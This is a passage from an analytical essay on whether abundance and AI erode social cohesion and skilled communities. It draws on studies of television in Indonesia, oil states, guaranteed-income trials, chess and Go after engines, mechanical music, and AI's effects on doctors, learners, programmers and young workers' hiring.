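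Each extra channel also reduced trust. About 25% of villagers said that people in general could be trusted, and each extra channel lowered that share by nearly four percentage points. Trust in people from the same village fell by about five points, but trust in immediate neighbours barely changed.

Olken also checked whether any of this damaged local government, using the publicly funded roads that every village in the survey was building. The plans and accounts went before open meetings, which Olken's staff attended. An extra channel cut attendance by about 3%, mostly among officials and informal leaders, but just as many people spoke, and they were no less likely to raise corruption or to act on it. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and on average about a quarter of the spending was unaccounted for. This share was no larger in villages with more channels, and by some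 measures it was smaller.

This study is the best evidence here that plenty by itself can lower cohesion, since nobody in these villages lost a job or a skill to television. It also counts against the idea that lower cohesion makes institutions fail. However, an earlier experiment by Olken in the same villages found that inviting more people to the meetings did little to reduce theft, which suggests that lower attendance would not do much harm either.

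A second test, using national surveys from before and after private television arrived, found that each extra channel cut the chance of taking part in any social group by 2.4 percentage points. It relied on village heads' reports of which channels they could receive. When Olken used those reports for the Java villages, the effects there disappeared, perhaps because the heads counted channels too fuzzy to watch. The average Indonesian village had 2.8 of four common types of group in 1990 and 3.2 in 2003, so television may have held back a community life that was growing for other reasons.

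### Governments with their own money

According to the argument from bargaining power, a government with a large income of its own will stop needing its citizens. Oil states are the closest existing examples. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested three reasons: governments that tax lightly and spend generously face less pressure to share power, oil income can pay for larger security forces, and oil wealth doesn't bring the schooling and skilled jobs that usually come with growth.

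Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. They followed individual countries over much longer periods to see whether each became less democratic as its income from resources rose. Generally it didn't, and in some of their tests resources seemed to help democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that the harm does appear after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. Once governments took over the oil fields, rulers controlled the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, a new source of wealth matters politically when it makes rulers less dependent on the people they govern.

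Norway found oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy. It saves the revenue in a public fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year. Norwegians still pay high taxes, so their government still depends on their work, and about seven in ten say that most people can be trusted, one of the highest shares in the world. Norway shows that a society can receive enormous unearned wealth without losing its cohesion, but it started with better institutions than most. The long dispute among political scientists is also about who governs rather than whether citizens trust each other, and a country can stop holding free elections without that trust declining.

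### Cheques without work

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in North Carolina in 1997 and shared half of the profits among all its adult members, whether or not they worked. The payments came to roughly $4,000 a year each in the period that Randall Akee and colleagues studied. Another research team had been following Cherokee and non-Cherokee children in the area since 1993, so the economists could compare families that got the money with neighbours who didn't. In *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), they found that parents who got the money didn't work less. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling by age 21. It also cut the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%.

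A later study by many of the same researchers found that children from the poorer families were more likely to vote when they grew up, though their parents' turnout didn't change. Other researchers found that accidental deaths among the Cherokee increased in the months when large payments arrived. The casino also created jobs, and the tribe decided for itself how to divide the profits. Elsewhere, casino money has strained communities. The Pechanga Band in California removed hundreds of members after opening a casino. Tribal leaders said those members' ancestry didn't qualify them, while the members blamed greed.

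Basic-income trials give people regular cash without requiring them to work. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They worked slightly more than a comparison group. Fewer than a third of them answered a survey, but those who did reported higher life satisfaction and more trust in other people and in institutions. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month, and spent much of the freed time on leisure. In a German trial, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as much as before, slept longer and spent more time with other people.

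None of these trials looks like the start of a social breakdown. But their recipients were scattered among people who still had to work, so the trials could hardly have changed the life of a whole community. A Canadian experiment in the 1970s came closer by offering a guaranteed income to everyone in the town of Dauphin, Manitoba. *Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017) estimates that the share of people in work fell by about 11 percentage points, and attributes nearly a third of the drop to living in a town where others had the same offer. People seem to stop working more readily when their neighbours can stop too. However, hospital admissions in Dauphin fell compared with similar places.

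Another experiment from that decade, the guaranteed-income trials in Seattle and Denver, touches on Durkheim's idea that need keeps marriages together. Researchers reported that couples who got the money separated more often. Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker (1990) reanalysed the data and found no such effect, and the question was never fully settled.

In all these cases, people got money while their skills kept their value. Patients still needed a Cherokee nurse who received a casino cheque, and a Finn on basic income could still look for a job. The trials weaken the idea that free income makes people idle or cuts them off from others, but they provide little evidence about the website programmers on a salary for life.

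### Calhoun's mice

People who expect abundance to end badly often cite an experiment on mice. In 1968 John B. Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put eight mice in a pen about 2.7 metres square, with no predators and more food, water and nesting places than they could use. The colony grew to about 2,200. Then mothers began to neglect or attack their young, and many males withdrew and did little but eat, sleep and groom themselves. Births stopped, and the last mice died a few years later.

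Calhoun's explanation resembles the erosion hypothesis. He thought that too many young mice had survived for the social positions available, and that mice with no position never learned to court or to raise young. But the pen combined unlimited food with extreme crowding, at about 300 mice per square metre of floor, and the young mice couldn't leave. Calhoun had no second pen with the same food and more room, so nobody can tell whether plenty did any harm. Jonathan Freedman, who ran crowding experiments on people for *Crowding and Behavior* (1975), found no general damage from density. Mice also can't invent new positions, whereas the people of Edward River, who faced an unfamiliar problem with their houses, made up a ceremony and gave the younger men a part in it.

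### Control, speed and rank

| Case | What became plentiful | How fast | Who controlled the supply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward River | Steel axes, then other goods | Decades | Missionaries, then the state | Beliefs lasted; serious violence and neglect by 1988 |
| Siane | Steel axes | About 20 years | Local traders at first | More ceremony, more fighting |
| Skolt Sámi | Fast travel | Under ten years | Outside manufacturers and fuel suppliers | Herds concentrated in few hands |
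| Java | Entertainment | About ten years | National broadcasters | Less participation and trust; road projects no worse |
| Norway | Public money | Decades | Elected governments | High trust |
| Eastern Cherokee | Family income | A few years | The tribe | Better outcomes for poor children |

The clearest difference between the good and bad outcomes in these cases is who controlled the supply. The results were mostly good where the people affected decided how the new wealth reached them, as the Cherokee and the Norwegians did. Where outsiders decided, older men lost their trade because a missionary chose who deserved an axe, and herders lost theirs because of fuel prices. Java fits this pattern poorly, because nobody forced villagers there to watch television and they still trusted one another less.

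Speed matters less than Durkheim would have expected. The Cherokee payments began within a year or two and did little visible damage. Speed mattered more for the Skolts, because the first families to buy machines gained an advantage that latecomers couldn't overcome. Rank helps to predict who will lose, since the older Yir Yoront men had built their standing on axes, which became common. It doesn't predict whether everyone else will suffer, and women with their own axes did not share the men's loss of rank.

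Outside domination is the hardest feature to judge, because it nearly always comes with control over the supply. Societies that managed their own plenty may also have been stronger beforehand, as Norway was. Six well-known cases aren't enough to separate these explanations, and anthropologists may have studied these communities because something was already going wrong there.

AI shares features with several cases in the table. A few companies control the supply of the best models, and the models' answers devalue skills that carry rank, as the steel axe did. But unlike the Yir Yoront, who had no vote on how the mission store was run, most people who use those models live under governments they elect, which can tax the companies and set conditions on them.

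## Do communities of skill survive once machines do better?

Like the website programmers on a salary for life, chess grandmasters have knowledge that nobody needs. Anyone with a phone can get a better move than the world champion would find, free and within seconds. Yet chess has not dwindled, so more than the need for answers can hold a skilled community together. Go players have also faced machines that play better than they do since 2016, and musicians have lived with recordings for more than a century. The three communities have fared differently.

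### Chess since Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. In 2006 Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to a program running on a desktop computer, and champions have since had no reason to play engines on even terms.

The number of strong players has grown anyway. Friedel (2025), in *Chess Statistics Today*, counts 524 grandmasters in 1993 and between 1,730 and 1,800 in 2025. The title lasts for life, so the total would rise even if fewer people were earning it, but Friedel puts the number of active grandmasters at 700 to 1,000, more than the total in 1993. India had two grandmasters then and has at least 75 now. Friedel also counts 502,209 players with a rating for games at the slow, traditional speed, but this figure is harder to compare with the past because the international federation, FIDE, has lowered its minimum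 rating several times. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players*, an unofficial site that uses FIDE's data, showed 297,286 active players in June 2026.

Most chess now happens online. *The Board Report* (2026), published by the website Chess.com, gives 9.7 million daily users and 2.6 billion games for the first three months of the year. The daily figure is a better guide than the site's 250 million "members", which are registered accounts, many of them surely dormant. Much of this boom followed the pandemic lockdowns and the 2020 television series *The Queen's Gambit*; engines didn't cause it. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) highlights human players: Gukesh Dommaraju becoming the youngest world champion, Magnus Carlsen winning $250,000 at an esports event, and a Netflix documentary about Judit Polgar. A company writing about its own growth will choose cheerful examples, but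 it's telling that all of these are about people rather than computers.

Engines changed how people learn chess. Strong players used to adjourn long games overnight and analyse the position with friends and trainers until morning. Organisers dropped adjournments in the 1990s because computers could do this analysis better, and players lost a small occasion to work together. On the other hand, a talented child who lives far from any master can now get expert criticism of every game. In May 2026 *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* reported that the Turkish teenager Yağız Kaan Erdoğmuş had become the youngest player to reach a rating of 2700, a level that only a few dozen people hold.

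Chess may become less varied as players rely on AI. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a study of online chess, found that the openings people played became less diverse as they gained experience with AI feedback, with a correlation of −0.59. The study also compared the days just before and after changes to the platform, some of which affected the AI analysis and some of which didn't, which makes coincidence less likely. In a survey for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of the chess experts who answered thought that heavy reliance on AI had made players' styles more alike. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the first study.

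Engines have also made opponents harder to trust. In 2019 FIDE took action against Igors Rausis, a grandmaster caught using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and he lost his title. Online, any player can open an engine in another browser tab. Chess.com watches players by camera in its prize events for titled players, and *State of Chess* (2026) lists proctoring among its regular updates. Suspicion also does damage. In November 2025 FIDE's management filed an ethics complaint against Kramnik over his public accusations against other players. The community has kept going, but it has had to build a policing system it didn't need in 1990.

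Correspondence chess has no such policing. Players have days to think and nobody can watch them, so the sport's governing body allows engines. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. People still play, mostly because they enjoy guiding an engine well, but few others follow the results.

Money in chess has moved towards the platforms where people play each other. Perhaps a few dozen players live comfortably on prize money. Sherwood News reports that the best players often charge more than $100 an hour for lessons, and that even the superstars' earnings are small compared with Chess.com's revenue of over $100 million a year. In 2026 the investment firm CVC announced that it would buy into Chess.com, whose main product is games against other people.

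### Go since AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. When Lee retired in 2019, he said in a statement that even the world's number one would now be below "an entity that cannot be defeated" (*World champion Go player retires*, The Next Web, 2019). He gave a second reason in a 2024 interview (*Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, reprinted in The Star, 2024). He had learned Go as an art in which a move expressed the player, and he could no longer enjoy it once an algorithm set the standard. He had also been quarrelling with the Korean professional players' association for years, so AI may not have been the only reason he retired. But his loss resembles that of the bird expert whom strangers stopped consulting, except that his skill remained extremely rare among people.

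Go professionals who kept playing got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo, move quality rose significantly. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and those moves were more often good. Lee, who now sometimes admires the technology, accepts this. At a Seoul event in September 2026, according to Jang (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, Lee compared the gap between Lee's play and that of Shin Jin-seo, today's number one, to the difference between heaven and earth. In July, Shin Jin-seo had beaten the program KataGo two games to one, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. Koo (2026), in *Customized Youth Employment Measures Are Urgent*, found the match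 moving despite that advantage.

New ideas don't necessarily make play more varied, because everyone can adopt the same ones. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard sequences that Go players use to divide up a corner of the board. For about 15 years, the four most popular sequences made up 8% to 13% of all those played. Soon after strong programs became public in 2017, the top four's share reached 37%. The new most popular sequence had hardly ever appeared before. The best professionals converged more than the weakest, probably because the programs don't explain their choices and it takes skill to learn from them. Players also got through these sequences faster and used the time they saved later in the game, where nobody can prepare.

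Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, looks at 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and finds only a modest, short-lived disturbance from AI. The two results are compatible because Beheim analyses the first two moves of a game, whereas Choi and colleagues analyse an eight-move exchange in one corner, where players can learn far more from a program. Beheim also finds that openings had already been growing less diverse as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of such studies, therefore warns against attributing convergence to AI when the internet may have started it.

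The same caution applies to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), which measures how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another, move by move, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern professionals tolerate more of this interdependence than their predecessors did, which brings their play closer to that of the engines. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to learning from AI. But in their data it began around 2008, when the best programs still needed a head start of seven or more stones against a professional, so professionals could learn little from them. The sharp rise between 2016 and 2019 fits the AI explanation much better.

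Go professionals traditionally learned from each other. Opponents normally reviewed their game together afterward, so Beheim treats a record of who played whom as a map of who shared ideas. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who now train daily with KataGo and try to reproduce its moves. Shin's moves match the program's first choice more than 37% of the time. But elite study circles were mostly male, and female players have used AI to get the training those circles denied them. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, complains that creativity is gone, but also notes that Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament in 2022. Steel axes had a similar effect at Cape York, where they weakened a social structure but also freed people it had held back.

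Formal schooling in Go survives on a small scale. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association, trains about 60 would-be professionals every weekend. Its instructors teach manners and professional duties as well as moves, and the trainees' results decide who turns professional. South Korea's best-known Go school, the Go department at Myongji University, stopped admitting students in 2025 after the university cited falling interest in the game.

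The audience seems to be shrinking too. In the year to March 2025, the Nihon Ki-in's income from membership fees fell from ¥397 million to ¥380 million and its general reserves fell by ¥133 million. It budgeted for another deficit the following year. Its reform committee (2025) warned that if the losses continue, net assets will drop below ¥500 million and the association will struggle to keep enough cash to operate safely. In South Korea, people in their twenties and thirties made up only 9% of Go players in 2021, according to *Go Rank and Grade System Standardized*, an Asia Business Daily article on a government plan to attract more of them.

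AlphaGo explains little of Go's decline in Japan. Japanese leisure surveys counted roughly ten million Go players in the early 1980s, and the game had lost most of them before AlphaGo's 2016 match. Many other Japanese pastimes also lost participants in 2024 (Japan Productivity Center, 2025). In *8 years later*, a post on Google's own blog, Lee (2024) claims that the match made Go more popular in Korea. Chess and Go players both faced unbeatable machines, but chess boomed while Go's players grew older. Television, streaming and teenagers' habits probably mattered more than the machines in both cases.

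### Sousa's prediction

In 1906 the American bandleader John Philip Sousa published *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, an attack on the phonograph and the player piano, which plays itself from a paper roll. Sousa argued that children wouldn't practise if they could hear music without effort, and that it was therefore "simply a question of time" before amateurs disappeared, followed by the teachers who made their living from lessons. He told Congress the same year that young people used to sing together in front of their houses on summer evenings, and that the machines would leave Americans without "a vocal cord". He had a motive to exaggerate, because record companies paid composers nothing and he was lobbying for the royalty that Congress granted in 1909. But his claims were definite enough to check.

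He was wrong about instruments at first. American factories made about 365,000 pianos in 1909, the most in the country's history, three years after the article appeared. By 1923 more than half of new pianos were player pianos, so sales were being kept up by machines that replaced playing. Then radio and better records arrived, and output fell to about 130,000 in 1929, before the Depression had taken effect. The piano never recovered its place in the American home. The guitar took over much of its role from the 1960s. Americans now buy more than two million guitars a year, but many are probably rarely played, so neither rising nor falling sales reliably show how much people play.

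The collapse Sousa expected in musical work did not come either, at least not as soon as he implied. The census counted about 92,000 musicians and music teachers in 1900, 139,000 in 1910, 130,000 in 1920 and 165,000 in 1930. Per thousand people, the number rose from 1.2 to 1.5 and then slipped to 1.3. The census put performers and teachers together, so it can't show whether teachers alone lost work. The big loss came from sound film, which Sousa hadn't considered. Cinemas had employed some 20,000 musicians to accompany silent films, and most of them lost those jobs within a few years of the first talking pictures in 1927. The musicians' union refused to make records for most of 1942–44. The strike ended when record companies agreed to pay into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts, one of the few cases in which the owners of a new machine paid to keep the displaced skill in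 use.

Evidence on amateur playing is thin because nobody surveyed it in Sousa's day. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam cites music-industry surveys in which the share of American households with someone who played an instrument fell from 51% in 1978 to 38% in 1997. A Gallup poll for the same industry found 54% in 2003, which means either that millions of households took up an instrument in six years or that the surveys asked different questions. A 2012 government arts survey of individual adults found that about 12% had played in the past year. These figures show that people still play as amateurs, but not whether playing fell after 1906.

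Communal singing is even harder to measure. Government surveys found that 6.3% of adults sang in a choir in 1992 and 5.2% in 2008, while the trade association Chorus America puts the present figure at about one adult in six. There are no figures for the front-porch singing that Sousa remembered. He was probably right that it faded, but cars, air conditioning and television would also have drawn people off their porches.

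Sousa also didn't foresee that schools would take over the teaching. Thousands of American towns had their own brass band in his day, and most of those bands faded after the First World War. Schools started bands instead, many of them from the 1920s on, and have taught generations of children to play. The skill was still passed on, but beginners no longer sat beside the town's adults as they learned.

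### What survival depended on

Spectators of chess and Go care who is playing. Engines play each other continuously online at a level no person can reach, but few people watch. Digital Watch notes that Go fans still prefer human players because of their personalities, mistakes and comebacks. Concert musicians also kept their audience because people had come to see them. The cinema musicians lacked this protection because people had come for the film, and they kept buying tickets when the music came from a loudspeaker.

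A contest also needs a way to keep machines out. Organizers can search and watch chess players at a board, but not correspondence players. Music has no rule against machines, but a live concert keeps them out fairly well because the audience can see who is on stage. Keeping machines out is getting more expensive, and it gets harder the further apart the players are.

Finally, nobody needs the result, so a Go professional can spend an hour on a move that KataGo would find in a second and no one is worse off. By contrast, until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories, insurers and aircraft makers employed rooms full of human "computers", many of them women, because they needed the sums. Once electronic machines did the sums faster, the occupation vanished within a couple of decades. People still do mental arithmetic for pleasure, and since 2004 a few dozen of them have met every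 two years for the Mental Calculation World Cup.

This last condition also limits how many people a surviving skill can support. The world has 700 to 1,000 active chess grandmasters, most of whom need to give lessons or have another job to get by, while the United States alone has about a million doctors. Attention goes mostly to the top few performers, so an occupation that depends on it can support far fewer people than one that meets a need.

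### Doctors, engineers and researchers

Medicine does not meet these conditions well. A patient with a lump needs to know whether it is cancer, and would be foolish to prefer a doctor's answer to a more accurate one from a machine. The law can keep machines out by allowing only licensed people to diagnose and prescribe. But licences exist to protect patients, which is a reason to let a machine in if it makes fewer mistakes than a doctor. Patients want a person for some parts of the job, much as audiences do at a concert. Those parts could keep many people employed, but perhaps none of them would be able to read a scan.

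The case for survival is weaker in engineering. People crossing a bridge don't usually care who calculated the load, and a contractor who must build the cheapest safe design has to use a machine if it finds that design. Law usually requires a named engineer to sign the plans, but that rule could remain after engineers lose the skill their signature is supposed to certify.

Research falls somewhere between. Scientists care a great deal about who made a discovery, and a journal could reserve space for work done without AI. This might work for some time in pure mathematics, where few outsiders need a given theorem soon, but it would be hard to defend to patients waiting for a cure. Researchers could therefore split into two communities, one that produces what others need and one that enjoys the subject, and only the first would have much claim on public money.

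Young doctors could train somewhat as chess players do, by practising on cases without the machine and then reviewing the results with the machine and a teacher. Chess players train this way because they get no help in tournaments. A hospital would have to give its doctors a similar reason by testing them unaided, and pay for the hours spent practising.

### What a pastime no longer does

A skill can survive as a pastime and still lose its social function. When families had to make their own music at home, a daughter who played the piano was useful to everyone in the room. Her great-granddaughter may play better and enjoy it more, but guests don't need her to play. Programmers may well hold contests in handwritten code twenty years from now, with cameras to prevent cheating, but the hotel owner would have no reason to call any of them.

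Pastimes have social functions that can be lost even while the game itself does well. Older men used to gather at Tapgol Park in central Seoul to play Go and janggi, or Korean chess, at outdoor tables. According to KIHASA's *Window on Korean Society* (2026), the district government announced in 2025 that it would remove the tables. Critics saw this as a way of pushing old people out. Kim and Kim (2026), in *오락제한에 따른 도심 내 공원공간의 사회적 기능 변화*, compared the park before and after the restrictions. People still came every day, but they mostly sat, and informal contact between them declined. AI did not cause this decline, and any of the men could still have played a stronger opponent on a phone at home.

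## What has AI done so far to groups that live by solving problems?

Chess players could carry on after Deep Blue because nobody needed their moves. Doctors and programmers lack that protection, and AI has been doing part of their work for about four years, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since then, researchers have measured what people can still do unaided, whom they ask for help, whether young people get hired, and how public forums are changing. Nobody has measured whether AI has changed trust or participation across a whole country, so the findings bear mostly on claim 1, that a skilled group shrinks or changes, and claim 2, that an institution loses its function.

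### Doctors without the software

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but only for some patients. This let Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compare how well the doctors did without the software before and after it arrived. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews their study of 1,443 examinations done without AI by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 before. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

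If that drop is real, very experienced doctors lost about a fifth of their ability to find adenomas within a season. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. The second group included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. Workload is a stronger alternative explanation. Including examinations that used the software, the clinics did 795 in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and doctors in a hurry see less. Zhou points out that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

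Other evidence on the same type of software is more comforting. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls their results reassuring. Doctors also generally do better with the software switched on. Zhou cites 44 randomised trials in which they found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that part of this gap comes from doctors getting worse at working without AI, though Zhou thinks one would have to check each trial to find out.

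This evidence supports only a weak version of claim 1. The doctors' work changed, and they may now need the software to perform as well as they once did without it, but they kept their jobs, patients and place in the hospital.

### Pupils and programmers

Experienced doctors who get rusty can practise to regain their skills, but beginners who never learn have none to regain, so the evidence on beginners matters more for whether skills are passed on.

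*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and others used a version, prepared with teachers' help, that gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only their usual books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, though it got the answers right only about half the time, and the hinting version raised them by 127%. All the students then sat a test without help. Those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the hinting version did about as well as the control group. The students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

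Three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had mixed results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a middling pupil from 50th to about 40th place in a group of 100. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee and found that an AI tutor added little to an ordinary practice website because pupils seldom used it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a middling student from 50th to about 64th place.

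Because the tools and the students differed so much, nobody can say for sure why the results differed. One plausible reason is that a teacher decided how pupils used the tutor in Sierra Leone, whereas the Tennessee pupils could ignore theirs. If so, the school still matters a good deal, which counts against claim 2 for schools, at least while teachers know the subject well enough to direct the AI. One drawback in the Sierra Leone trial was that the stronger pupils gained most.

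Professional programmers have to keep learning too, because their tools keep changing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 of them to complete two small tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The programmers with AI scored about four points lower out of 27, and they weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

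Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI into six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
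| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so more curious people may have asked better questions. Still, the two people with the highest scores did almost the same thing as the four who had the AI write everything, except that they spent a few more minutes finding out how the code worked. They weren't paid extra for this. Everyone got the same fee and was told to finish as quickly as possible, much as they would be at a firm with a deadline.

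Participants took the quiz within the hour, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasts. The experiment also used a 2024 model in a chat window, where people still have to think about what to type. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with newer assistants that carry out whole tasks. Both had ties to Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so the result runs against the company's commercial interest. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though press reports described them as junior programmers.

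Shen and Tamkin's preparations suggest that it will be hard to keep measuring unaided skill. In an early pilot, 35% of the people in the group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another platform and record everyone's screens.

These experiments show that people can finish a task without learning from it, which is how deskilling would begin. An hour with a new library is too short to show whether firms still turn beginners into experts, so the experiments don't establish claim 2.

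### Asking a colleague

In the website firm, the newcomer learned because a senior programmer sent back half the repairs. Anthropic studied how such exchanges had changed among its own staff in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), for which it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many now took their questions to its model Claude before asking a colleague. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. Another said they needed the rest of the team 80% less, but called the remaining 20% crucial. About half said that the way their team worked together hadn't changed.

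Some of them liked not having to take up a colleague's time. Others missed it, including one who said, "it is sad that I 'need' them less now." A senior engineer regretted that junior staff came by with questions less often, but said they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. If that is right, newcomers can still gain the knowledge while their ties to older colleagues weaken. The quiz results of Shen and Tamkin give some reason to doubt that junior staff learn faster, and so do the engineers who worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work.

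Anthropic's staff were describing their employer's main product, and not anonymously. The 53 interviewees were the first to reply, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented. But few workplaces had used AI as heavily by then, so what happened there next is informative. Fiona Fung, who leads the engineers behind the coding assistant Claude Code, said in a 2026 podcast that the work had begun to feel lonely because everybody spent so much time with their AI agents. *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company responded with hackathons and with lunches where engineers program in pairs and show each other how they use the tool. Fung considers both a success and says she learns something whenever she watches somebody else work.

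This is the adaptation hypothesis on a small scale. Within a year or so, people noticed that a tie had weakened and built something to replace it. But the only evidence that it worked is Fung's own account, and the circumstances were unusually favorable, since the company was rich and growing fast and its managers went looking for the problem. The lunches are also scheduled, so a manager can cancel them, unlike the old conversations, which happened because someone was stuck.

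Other companies have had a harder time. Rogelberg describes Meta employees, part of a group of 6,500, who complained that their work on AI models was menial and involved little human contact. The company's technology chief promised more money for travel and social events, and better snack areas. Meta had also laid off 8,000 people that year, which would hurt morale at any company, so it is hard to tell how much of the discontent was due to AI.

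*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether people with AI still need a partner. In 2024 the researchers ran one-day product workshops with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs made up of one technical and one commercial specialist, and gave half of each group an AI assistant. Judges then scored the proposals. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with the assistant therefore did at least as well as two people without it, and almost as well as two people with it.

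Without AI, technical people mostly proposed technical solutions and commercial people commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Durkheim thought specialists form social bonds because each lacks what the other has, but here AI supplied what each lacked within a day. People working alone with AI reported as much enthusiasm as those who had a human partner and no AI. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top 10%, which gives a company that wants outstanding ideas a reason to keep its teams.

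The pairs worked together for a day, so the experiment can't measure what colleagues of ten years provide. But it shows that a manager could halve a team and see no drop in average quality. This is evidence about a motive for claim 2. It would become evidence for claim 2 itself if companies shrank their teams and nobody then did the teaching and vouching that team members used to do for one another.

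### The first job

The website firm hired no newcomer the year after its customers began to leave. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for that pattern in records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there would now be 110 if those jobs had kept pace. There are 89, which is 19% fewer. The same sum gave 15% with data up to July 2025. (The 13% that the first version of the paper reported came from another method.)

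Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline appears in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but not in those where they use it to help with their own work. Total employment kept growing, even in the most exposed group, so these records contain no sign of mass unemployment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim their findings show that AI is the cause. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Their sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, few of them very small, so it would miss young people who joined start-ups.

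Denmark offers a sharper test because data there show which workplaces use chatbots. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and teaching, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT came out, workers who used chatbots earned about the same as similar workers who didn't, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Young Danes in exposed occupations had lost ground, as young Americans had, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots hadn't cut young people's jobs any more than other workplaces had.

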